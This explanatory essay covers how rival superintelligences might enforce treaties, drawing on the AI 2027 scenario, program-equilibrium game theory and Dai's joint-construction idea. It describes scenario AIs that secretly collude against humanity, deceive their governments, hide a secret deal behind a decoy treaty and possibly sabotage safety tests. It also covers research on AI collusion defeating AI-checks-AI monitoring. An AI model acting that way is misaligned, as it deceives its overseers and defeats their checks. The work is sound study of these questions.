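# Enforcing treaties between superintelligences by replacing chips and inspecting code

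## How the deals in AI 2027 are meant to bind

Enforcing a treaty between superintelligences means getting two AI systems, each far more capable than any human and neither trusting the other, to keep an agreement. No pair of AI systems has yet had to do this, so for now it is a problem for game theory and forecasting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, describes one way it could be done. It follows a race between an American and a Chinese AI company to two alternative endings. In both, the rival AIs jointly design a third AI to uphold their bargain, and let it replace both them and the chips they ran on.

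Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, which he wrote with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander turned their text into a readable narrative, published on 3 April 2025. The online version states that its goal is "predictive accuracy" and that it makes no recommendation. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The title gives the year the authors considered the single most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later, as they explained in a November 2025 note.

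AI 2027 has two endings, which branch from the same point in October 2027. The "race" ending was written first because its writers thought it the most plausible course, and the more hopeful "slowdown" ending was written second. AI 2027 acknowledges that by then it is guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than its writers, and compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The two deals therefore illustrate a mechanism but are not evidence that it would work.

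The story has a large cast, but the deals need only six names:

- OpenBrain is the fictional American company that leads the field.
- DeepCent is its Chinese counterpart, usually some months behind.
- Agent-5 is OpenBrain's superintelligence in the race ending. It secretly serves its predecessor, Agent-4, and not the company.
- Safer-4 is OpenBrain's superintelligence in the slowdown ending, and it does pursue the goals its makers intended.
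- DeepCent-2 is the Chinese superintelligence in both endings. It cares nothing for China.
- Consensus-1 is the jointly designed successor AI that replaces both rivals.

### Why two sides can miss a deal they both want

Consensus-1 has to overcome a problem older than AI. War destroys value, so two rational sides should always find some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. He starts from two parties who can divide $100 if they agree on a split. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both are better off with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

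One reason they may still fight is bluffing, since each side has an interest in misstating what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The other reason, which matters more here, is that strength can shift over time. Fearon models this with a stake that pays out period after period. Suppose the $100 stake is land that yields $10 a year, and each year's income is valued at nine tenths of the previous year's, so that the whole stream is worth $100 today. One side has an even chance of winning a war this year but an 80 per cent chance from next year on. Next year its rival could expect 0.2 × $100 − $20 = $0 from fighting, so the rival would have to accept any demand, and the rising side could take everything. The rising side can therefore offer at most this year's $10 today, whereas fighting today is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to its rival. The rival attacks, although a lasting even split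 would have given each side $50.

In Fearon's model, the declining side prefers to attack when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining side's cost of war, measured in years of income from the whole stake, and δ is the weight of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example, the left-hand side of the inequality is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.02.

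This is a commitment problem, in which two parties would both gain from a deal but cannot make it because at least one would later profit from breaking it and could do so freely. In Fearon's account, the deal fails even though the parties have no secrets from each other, know each other's motives and agree about who would win a war. Whatever they intend now, their circumstances will change in a way that gives one of them a reason to break the deal. Greater intelligence on both sides would therefore not solve the problem by itself. Neither would a perfect lie detector, because a rising power can sincerely promise restraint and still profit later from breaking the promise.

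Repeated dealings do not always help either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. Parties who expect to meet again sustain many bargains by threatening to retaliate against cheating, but a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate. Two AIs that could each destroy the other are in much the same position.

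Fearon mentions two ways to make such an agreement hold. A strong enough third party could guarantee it, or states could reliably transfer the sources of military power. He points out that a rising state may even want to give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked for it. The arrangement in *AI 2027* combines the two solutions. Computing power is the main source of strength in the story, and both sides hand theirs to a guarantor they have built for the purpose.

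Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided, which Fearon had treated as a possible separate cause of war, are also commitment problems. That would include a contest over which of two AIs will dominate. They could draw lots, but the loser would have to honour the result. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to states racing towards superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war and attributes this more to commitment problems than to bluffing.

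Enforcing a deal is a separate task from agreeing on its terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides almost every international agreement into two phases. The parties first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, and are then tempted to cheat on the one they chose. If they expect to deal with one another for a long time, they have less reason to cheat but more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with those terms for longer. By that reasoning, a treaty that binds forever should be the hardest to negotiate. In *AI 2027* the bargaining takes almost no time. Whether or not that is realistic, the enforcement device could be sound or unsound.

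### The slowdown ending

In December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. China fears that the gap will soon be impossible to close and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. This closely matches Fearon's account of declining power. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an inspection agency. Both countries have already been working on technical means of verification, including monitoring devices attached to the chips.

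The two governments reach no deal in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that "the main problem is not technical but political", because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, whatever its own engineers think. The second reason is at least partly a doubt about verification, so the failed deal is weaker evidence than it looks that the engineering was ready and only political will was missing. Washington responds by tightening export controls and requiring tamper-resistant devices, including location trackers, on all chips.

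By June 2028 both sides have superintelligences, and the AIs in effect steer a new summit. Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 only pretends to share its makers' goals. The American diplomats offer to prove it if Beijing gives them access to DeepCent-2's weights, the numbers that determine what a trained neural network does. Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests, designed by Safer-4, that the Chinese can run in their own datacentres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged them and ask how long it has been in charge of security there, and the talks get no further.

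The obstacle at each step is that a check controlled by one side gives the other little assurance. AI 2027 raises the same problem in a footnote on lie detectors for humans, which might in principle have let the White House warn Beijing convincingly. According to the footnote, Beijing would not trust an American-built detector, and the Chinese AI might have rigged a Chinese-built one.

In July DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. It admits, in deniable terms, that it is entirely misaligned (its goals are not those its makers wanted). It would like to gather power and pursue research puzzles forever, and it would sell out the Chinese population for little in return. Safer-4 replies that its own training succeeded and that it works for its American masters. They quickly reach a deal. Safer-4 and its backers are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources of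 space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 leaves Earth almost entirely to Safer-4, and will accept the overthrow of the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of space.

Neither AI trusts the other, and both know it. They therefore agree on a mechanism:

1. They write a "decoy" treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries nearly everything they want.
2. They jointly design Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. That duty overrides any later order and any attempt to retrain it.
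3. They design hardware that can run only Consensus-1.
4. Both countries replace their old chips and AIs with the new ones and check each other's progress by "standard international monitoring protocols".

The same mechanism enforces both the decoy deal and the secret deal it hides. Safer-4 accurately reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Neither side has to find every chip. Once a supermajority of the chips in both countries run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win what AI 2027 calls a "tough civil war" against its own machines.

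In August the chip factories switch to producing tamper-evident chips, which show whether anyone has interfered with them. The two sides upgrade their datacentres in step so that neither gains by backing out midway. This will take several months. According to a footnote, they can replace the most important chips first, so that defecting would hurt the defector early on. In October the new chips are "a significant minority of the total", and the treaty is holding.

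That is the last report on the replacement, and a significant minority is well short of the supermajority that was supposed to make the treaty safe. The wording also changes. In July the hardware can run one named AI, but in August the chips run "treaty-compliant AIs", which would require a chip to recognise a whole class of approved systems. The name Consensus-1 does not appear in this ending after July, and the AI that people consult in 2029 is a descendant of Safer-4. In 2030 a drone-assisted coup, which the superintelligences on both sides have planned for years, topples the Chinese government, so if the device worked, it enforced the bargain between the AIs rather than the treaty that Beijing thought it had signed.

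### The race ending

The other version is a few paragraphs long. During 2028, DeepCent-2 recognises that Agent-5 is manipulating its humans as DeepCent-2 would in its place. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against humanity. Each then persuades its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm.

In 2029, with their arsenals full, the American and Chinese governments agree to stop their arms buildup. As the centrepiece of the deal, their AIs propose replacing themselves with a "consensus" successor, whose official goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two AIs design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware together, under the motto "trust, but verify". With international monitors watching, America ceremoniously replaces the chips that ran Agent-5, and China does something similar.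 The public terms are a sham, because Consensus-1 really serves the two AIs it replaces.

| | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain between the AIs | July 2028, on an offer from DeepCent-2 | Some time in 2028, terms not given |
| Start of the replacement | August 2028 | 2029 |
| Duty of Consensus-1 | Enforce the treaty, ahead of any later order or retraining | Officially, everyone's flourishing; in fact, its parents' interests |
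| New hardware | Runs only the successor | Co-designed; nothing on what else it could run |
| Share of chips to replace | A supermajority is enough | All that ran the old AI |
| Pace | Several months, both sides in step | Not given |
| Last report | A "significant minority" replaced | Consensus-1 in place with "no rival" |
| Left unsaid | How each AI checks the design; how inspectors watch the factories; when the replacement ends | How each AI checks the design; what upheld the AIs' pact before 2029 |

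In the race ending, the AIs reach their understanding in 2028, but Consensus-1, the machine that could enforce it, arrives only in 2029. In between, both countries build weapons at great speed under AI direction, and something must have kept either AI from using that year to get ahead. A shared interest in deceiving the humans may have been enough, since neither AI could expose the other without exposing itself, though AI 2027 does not say so. If that was enough for a year, it is unclear how much the AIs still needed Consensus-1.

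### The general claim and its working parts

Both endings rely on a short note, Appendix P, headed "Superintelligence-enabled coordination technology". In it Kokotajlo and colleagues present the joint successor as one possible mechanism and describe two forms of it. The successor can pursue a compromise between the two parties' interests, roughly as in the race ending, or it can simply be bound to obey the agreed treaty, as in the slowdown ending. They think building it is impossible today but will be easy once superintelligence alignment is solved, because whoever can make such a system follow a company's specification can make it follow a treaty. They expect the replacement to be "tricky", since both sides must confirm that it is really happening, but they say the process "eliminates the need for trust or goodwill on either side".

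Taken literally, that goes further than the argument behind it. The appendix supports the claim by describing what a cheat would face: a fight against the part of its own infrastructure that had already changed over, as well as against its adversary, and a hunt for any datacentres it had hidden. The authors' own verdict is that breaking the treaty would be "an extremely risky idea". So a party could still cheat but would expect to lose by it, and how much it would expect to lose depends on how well each of five parts works:

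- **A successor bound to the treaty.** Someone must be able to build an AI that keeps to the terms for good, including against later orders from either parent.
- **A check on its design.** Each side must satisfy itself that the other has not slipped in a hidden loyalty. The appendix passes over this. Knowing how to align an AI lets a builder make a faithful successor, but a suspicious partner also needs proof that the builder did so, and that was exactly what nobody could supply at the summit in June 2028.
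- **Chips that run only the successor.** Otherwise either side could agree to the replacement and later load its old AI onto the new machines.
- **A gradual, matched replacement.** Neither side may get far enough ahead at any stage to profit from stopping.
- **Converted machines that police the rest.** This part lets the parties tolerate some hidden chips, and it begins to work only when the successor controls enough real power.

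The AIs don't read each other's code in either ending. In the slowdown ending, the Americans ask for DeepCent-2's weights in June and don't get them, and the July bargain goes ahead anyway. Inspection seems more feasible in the race ending, because Agent-4 has rewritten much of its own network as readable, though very long and arcane, program code to create Agent-5, but the deal doesn't make use of this. The two AIs work together on the design of their successor and share only that design. Each can keep its own workings private because it is about to give up its power to break the agreement. Game theorists have worked out in some detail what happens under the opposite arrangement, in which the rivals stay in charge and each reads the other's program before acting.

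## How programs that read each other's code can make binding promises

Programs can make a kind of promise that people cannot, because a rival can read a program before dealing with it. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code as input and then chooses a move for its player. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined the concept and showed that code reading can sustain a deal between players who meet only once and have no reason to trust each other.

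The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two parties to a treaty can each honour it (cooperate) or break it (defect), with these payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the rival |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the rival | 1 each |

Each party does better by defecting, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Both parties therefore defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. This is a commitment problem in its simplest form. Letting programs make the choice doesn't change the outcome if the programs ignore each other's code.

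### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both owners submit it, the texts match and each owner gets 3. If one owner submits any other program instead, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects and that owner gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium. Several people found this program independently. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

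CliqueBot is brittle for the same reason. In episode 49 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld describes two ways to break it by accident. One owner might leave an extra space in the code. Or the two owners might write the same rule differently, one as "cooperate if the texts are equal, otherwise defect" and the other as "defect if the texts differ, otherwise cooperate". In either case the texts don't match, so both programs defect.

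A program can fool tests that are looser than an exact match. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament, held around 2014, in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway. Two superintelligences built by rival companies would share very little code, so they could use CliqueBot only if they first agreed on a text, character for character, and both ran it.

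### Searching for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what its rival will do, however the rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that try to prove things about each other. They can cooperate without identical code, and no opponent can exploit them. The analysis assumes the programs have unlimited computing time, which no real machine has. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version with limited computing time.

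DupocBot searches through every possible formal proof of up to k characters, where k is a fixed number, for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. A machine can check each proof line by line, and the proof system proves only true statements.

Against a program that always defects, the statement DupocBot tries to prove is false, so no proof exists and DupocBot defects. Against a program that always cooperates, a proof exists, and DupocBot finds it and cooperates if k is large enough. If k were only ten characters, DupocBot would find no proof and defect. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for a statement this simple.

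The hard case is DupocBot playing against itself, because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates. Most people expect that such a proof would have to show that the program proves that the program proves, and so on without end, and so could never fit within k characters. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues polled about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members on what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect.

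They were wrong, because both copies cooperate once k is large enough. The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let C stand for the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

1. Write a sentence, Ψ, which amounts to "if Ψ has a proof, then C". Formal logic allows sentences of this kind.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check proofs, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combined with what Ψ asserts, this gives C. A proof of Ψ would therefore yield a proof of C.
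3. Now look at DupocBot's code. If C has a short enough proof, both copies find it and cooperate, which makes C true.
4. Put steps 2 and 3 together: if Ψ has a proof, then C. But that is Ψ itself, so the argument up to this point is a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, C follows. This gives a finite proof of C, and both copies find it.

Only step 3 is about the programs. The rest is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic that a system can prove C if it can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true". The theorem turns a conditional fact that anyone can see in DupocBot's code into the unconditional fact that DupocBot needs before it will cooperate. The original theorem doesn't limit the length of proofs, but Critch had earlier proved a version that does, which guarantees that the proof fits within k characters for every sufficiently large k.

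Two DupocBots are also in equilibrium. DupocBot cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it, so an owner who switches to another program gets 3 if that program provably cooperates and at most 1 if it does not.

Löb's theorem can produce defection just as easily. Two CupodBots ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier of the two designs. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and colleagues warn that two human institutions may likewise be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, in which case inspecting each other could set off the betrayal. By that argument, mutual inspection helps two rivals only if each has first adopted the rule of cooperating when it finds proof that the other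 will cooperate.

The search is very slow if the program tries every string in alphabetical order, because the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any search order. If the programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A proof that is hard to find can be easy to check, so one side could supply it and the other could check it without trusting the source.

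A worse problem is that DupocBot defects against any program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even one that would cooperate. Today's AI systems are large neural networks, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network.

### Running the rival's program

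*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes an approach that doesn't use proofs. With a small probability ε, a program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Without the ε chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would never finish, because each simulation would start another inside it.

When the program plays against another of the same kind, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. If ε is 1 per cent, a chain runs through 100 programs on average. It stops when one of them cooperates without running a simulation, and every program above it copies that cooperation, so both real programs cooperate with certainty.

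A program that always defects gains a little from this trust. With probability ε it meets a cooperator and earns 5, and with probability 1 − ε it meets a defector and earns 1. On average it earns

5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

With ε at 1 per cent, a program that always defects earns 1.04 on average, far below the 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Constant defection earns less than cooperation as long as ε is under one half.

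Deterring an opponent that cheats only some of the time requires a tighter limit on ε. An opponent that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p² on average. This is highest at full honesty (p = 1) only when ε is at most one third. At ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02, slightly more than an honest one. A small ε prevents this too, but makes the chains of simulation longer.

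The design adapts tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Here the simulation replaces the previous round. The simulating program detects a betrayal in the simulation and retaliates in the real encounter, so the threat works even if the parties meet only once. This matters for Fearon's gunslingers, where retaliation could not deter because the victim would be dead.

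Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the simulating program would cooperate with one that searches for proofs. If the proof-searcher can prove that the simulator is certain to cooperate, it cooperates, and the simulator then either cooperates outright or copies that cooperation. The claim that the simulator cooperates is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's argument this means that it is provable. This is a large improvement on CliqueBot because the owners of two such programs would not have to agree on a design beforehand.

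Simulating a rival requires enough computing power to run it and a copy of its whole program, including any data the program relies on. The simulated rival must also behave as it would in reality.

### Which deals become enforceable

Programs can also enforce deals other than equal cooperation. The possible deals depend on each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when it responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the threat point is 1 for both players, because a player who defects always gets at least 1 and a rival who defects can hold it to that. Tennenholtz proved that any combination of strategies, including random ones, is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its threat point, and that no program equilibrium gives any player less. Game theorists call this type of result a folk theorem.

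The proof extends CliqueBot. Each player is supposed to submit the same program, which lists an agreed strategy and a punishment for every player. Each program compares the text of all the submissions and, if they match, plays its owner's part of the deal. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment listed for that player. This works for any game and any number of players.

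So many deals become enforceable because the punishment is severe but never carried out if everyone complies, so each party does better to accept any deal that beats the punishment. Suppose the text requires party A to honour the treaty always and lets party B break it on a coin toss. A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. This is a poor deal for A, but if A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. A different text could lower A's average to 1 and give B about 4.33.

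Reading code does not help the parties choose among these deals. If A submits the text for equal shares and B submits the one with the coin toss, the texts differ, so both programs punish and each party gets 1. Two programs that always defect also remain in equilibrium, since neither owner gains by being the only one to cooperate. Fearon divides an international agreement into bargaining and enforcement, and code reading deals with enforcement. The parties still have to settle the terms in some other way before they submit their programs.

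Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that simulate each other, provided both can read a shared source of random numbers, such as a public coin toss. They show that without one, this sturdier design cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's text comparison can.

### When each side sees only part of the code

All of these results assume that each program has the other's complete text. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) examined what happens when programs know less. The paper treats cooperation as collusion, because many safety schemes use one AI to check another and fail if the two AIs strike a deal. A treaty-maker has the opposite worry, that the AIs won't cooperate, but the mathematics is the same.

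Before turning to partial knowledge, Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the existing theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. To trust the results, a reader has to examine only ten definitions and trust Foundation, the existing Lean library of mathematical logic that the work builds on. More than half of the lines are for a single step. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the proof system can verify its own proofs efficiently, and Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker version of this that is still strong enough for DupocBot to cooperate with itself.

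The work also revealed a mistake by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They had stated that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but it defects against everyone once its search limit is large enough. If the program proves that its cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, it defects, and the implication is then trivially true because the program never cooperates. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists for every opponent. Since specialists misjudged a program of half a dozen lines, human negotiators should not rely on their intuition about longer ones.

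Duclaux and colleagues then settled what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. But exchanging the words in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof system that the programs use. Duclaux and colleagues therefore built a proof system that assigns the numbers 0 and 1 to the two actions without specifying which is which. Any proof in this system becomes an equally long proof when the actions are exchanged, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the search limit. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot's owner gets 5 and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

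The Lean proofs settle 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against itself. The other nine depend on an open problem in logic. In those cases, one program behaves well only because its own search for a proof fails, and the other would have to prove, within the same limit, that the search fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof is short enough.

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues replace the opponent's text with a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the programs the opponent might be running. The transparency level, t, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available signal removes. It is 0 when the signal gives no information and 1 when it identifies the program exactly. A program cooperates only if its belief gives a probability of at least α, the caution level, to programs with which it would cooperate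 under full transparency.

One theorem in the paper bears on treaties. Suppose each player can always exchange its program for another that looks the same to the rival but makes a different move. Then any equilibrium in which the players do not choose their programs at random has the same outcome as in the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Partial knowledge helps only if it would reveal the cheating itself. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing, which deters cheating only if the program cannot tell the test from the real occasion. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* describes a related problem. DeepCent-2 passes tests in June 2028, but the results reassure nobody because it may have sabotaged the tests.

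The experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, the two unconditional programs and several that simulate their opponent. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Under full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups, in which the probability of mutual cooperation was 1, 11/18 or 0. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9. To see which equilibrium players might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation. When they added two programs designed to defect against DupocBot or CupodBot and cooperate with every other program, the share fell to 97.5 per cent.

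They then lowered the transparency in steps of 0.01. At each level of caution they found a threshold. Below it no equilibrium was fully cooperative, and at or above it every simulated population reached full cooperation. With α at 0.8, for example, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection, and at t = 0.48 all the populations cooperated. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so the players needed a little over 1.4 bits. The thresholds depended on whether the signal tended to confuse programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike:

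| Caution (α) | Transparency needed when similar behaviour causes confusion | Transparency needed when similar code causes confusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mutual defection also remained an equilibrium throughout. The clean thresholds depend on a convention about the unsettled matches. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still led to full cooperation. Some cautious players could also cooperate at certain low levels of transparency, but not at the levels in between.

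These exact figures describe eight toy programs and would not transfer to real systems, but the link between caution and transparency probably would. A player that can tolerate occasional mistakes can cooperate on weak evidence. A state or an AI that would lose everything by misplacing its trust has to set α close to 1, and a partial view of its rival is then no longer enough for it to cooperate.

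### Language models that read and write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write them. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden. It was right 84 per cent of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code, so it was relying mostly on the logic rather than the names. Models have improved a great deal since, but these strategies were short, and nobody had written them to mislead a reader.

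In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The copies rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and each could study the code its opponent had submitted the round before. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to deceive where it helped, including through the way they presented their code. The deceptive copies tried to mislead their opponents but did not do much better than them. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled long-run competition among the three types, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could be stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers came to dominate.

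The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when past behaviour became the better guide. Simple reciprocal strategies did well. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about treaties between superintelligences, where there is no history to learn from and the first betrayal may end the interaction.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had o4-mini read another player's code and write the best reply to it, revising the reply after each trial. The players reached the best joint result almost at once in three simple coordination games. In a harder task, where two players had to gather food together, performance was unstable and fell in the later stages. The players shared their rewards in all these games, so neither had a reason to cheat. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) describes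 a similar method that puts the opponents' source code in the prompt. When there are too many opponents to fit, a summary of their behaviour can replace the code, which amounts to partial transparency.

Lin and colleagues used code rather than neural networks because they know of no workable way for one network to read another's weights. A network can have billions of weights, and a second network that took them all as input would have to be larger still. If each had to read the other, both would have to keep growing. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the weights without changing what the network computes. In this respect, the method suits the race ending of *AI 2027* better than the slowdown ending, because Agent-5 consists largely of readable code, while DeepCent-2's makers could offer only weights.

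### What the theory takes for granted

In Tennenholtz's model, the players give their programs to a shared computer, which compares the texts and runs them. Every result above depends on the computer doing both.

Replacing the chips ensures that the code each party shows is the code it runs. Otherwise, a party could display DupocBot while running a program that always defects. The other party's DupocBot would read the displayed code, prove that this code cooperates, and cooperate in return. The cheater would then get 5 and its rival 0. The proof would be valid, but it would be about a program that wasn't running. Attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it is running, is one attempt to prevent this.

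The shared computer also prevents either owner from replacing its program after the programs have read each other but before their moves take effect. This is easy to arrange in a game that lasts a fraction of a second. A treaty has to last for years, and in that time the shifts in power that Fearon describes could give one side a reason to replace its program.

If either guarantee fails, each party can change what its program does without the other noticing, and by the theorem of Duclaux and colleagues, both return to mutual defection. Two superintelligences would therefore need a machine that both can inspect and neither can alter. They could load it with a program from each side or a single program that serves both.

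## Building a joint successor instead of trusting the rival

In July 2008 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence and other advanced technology, that two AIs could settle their differences by building a third. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle, enforce their contracts and accept that each may know something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds what economists call agency costs, because the people who run the merged company still have their own aims and someone has to keep them in line for as long as it exists.

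Dai thought merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could create a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transfer all their information and assets to it. The third AI would have no private aims, so its makers would not need to supervise it forever. They would only have to check, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goals.

### Why a new machine is easier to check

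Dai remarked that this check seems much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running, but didn't explain why. One reason is that an existing AI runs on hardware its owner controls, so the owner decides what a visitor sees. The visitor could attach instruments to the processor, copy the memory and try to reconstruct the program, but this is hard even with a cooperative owner. With a new machine, both sides can watch every part being installed before the machine holds any secrets or power.

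A second reason is that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour. Builders don't have to work with an arbitrary program, though. They can restrict themselves to parts whose behaviour they can prove, and to ways of combining those parts that preserve the proof.

Tim Freeman used the first advantage in a proposal for proving one's source code to a stranger. Suppose A wants to show B that it runs program S. A agrees to let a new machine replace it, and A and B jointly monitor the machine's manufacture, so both see that it runs S. A then shuts down and gives the new machine everything it owns, so B is now dealing with a machine it knows runs S.

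In a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, Dai pointed out that this becomes a merger if B also shuts down and gives its resources to the same new machine, which runs a program both have approved. He called the technology secure joint construction and conjectured that it could enforce exactly the same agreements as reading each other's code. He reasoned that two AIs that can read each other's code will probably adopt the same decision procedure, which in effect makes them one machine in two places.

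Secure joint construction also addresses a question Dai left open in 2008. He had suggested that minds unable to merge could rewrite themselves to share a goal, while a trusted third party verified the change. Such groups might keep combining until only two were left, and he asked who the third party would be then. The rivals in *AI 2027* are in that position, and the machine they build together becomes the third party.

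The objection that it is hard to prove anything about a neural network applies to a joint successor too, since Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino’s Shortform*, thinks a superintelligence's "source code" is likely to be one. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* adds that AIs may have no explicit list of goals to merge. One reply to Marcellino was that superintelligences deep into an intelligence explosion may no longer be neural networks. Agent-5 in the race ending is an example of what they might look like instead.

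The objection weakens the second advantage of a new machine much more than the first. Two AIs that watch a network being loaded can be sure which weights the machine runs, even if neither can predict what those weights will do in every situation. They then have to judge the network's behaviour instead of the rival's honesty. They can study the network together for as long as they like before it has any power, though they may not be able to find a hidden loyalty in it.

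### Two games that enforce the same deals

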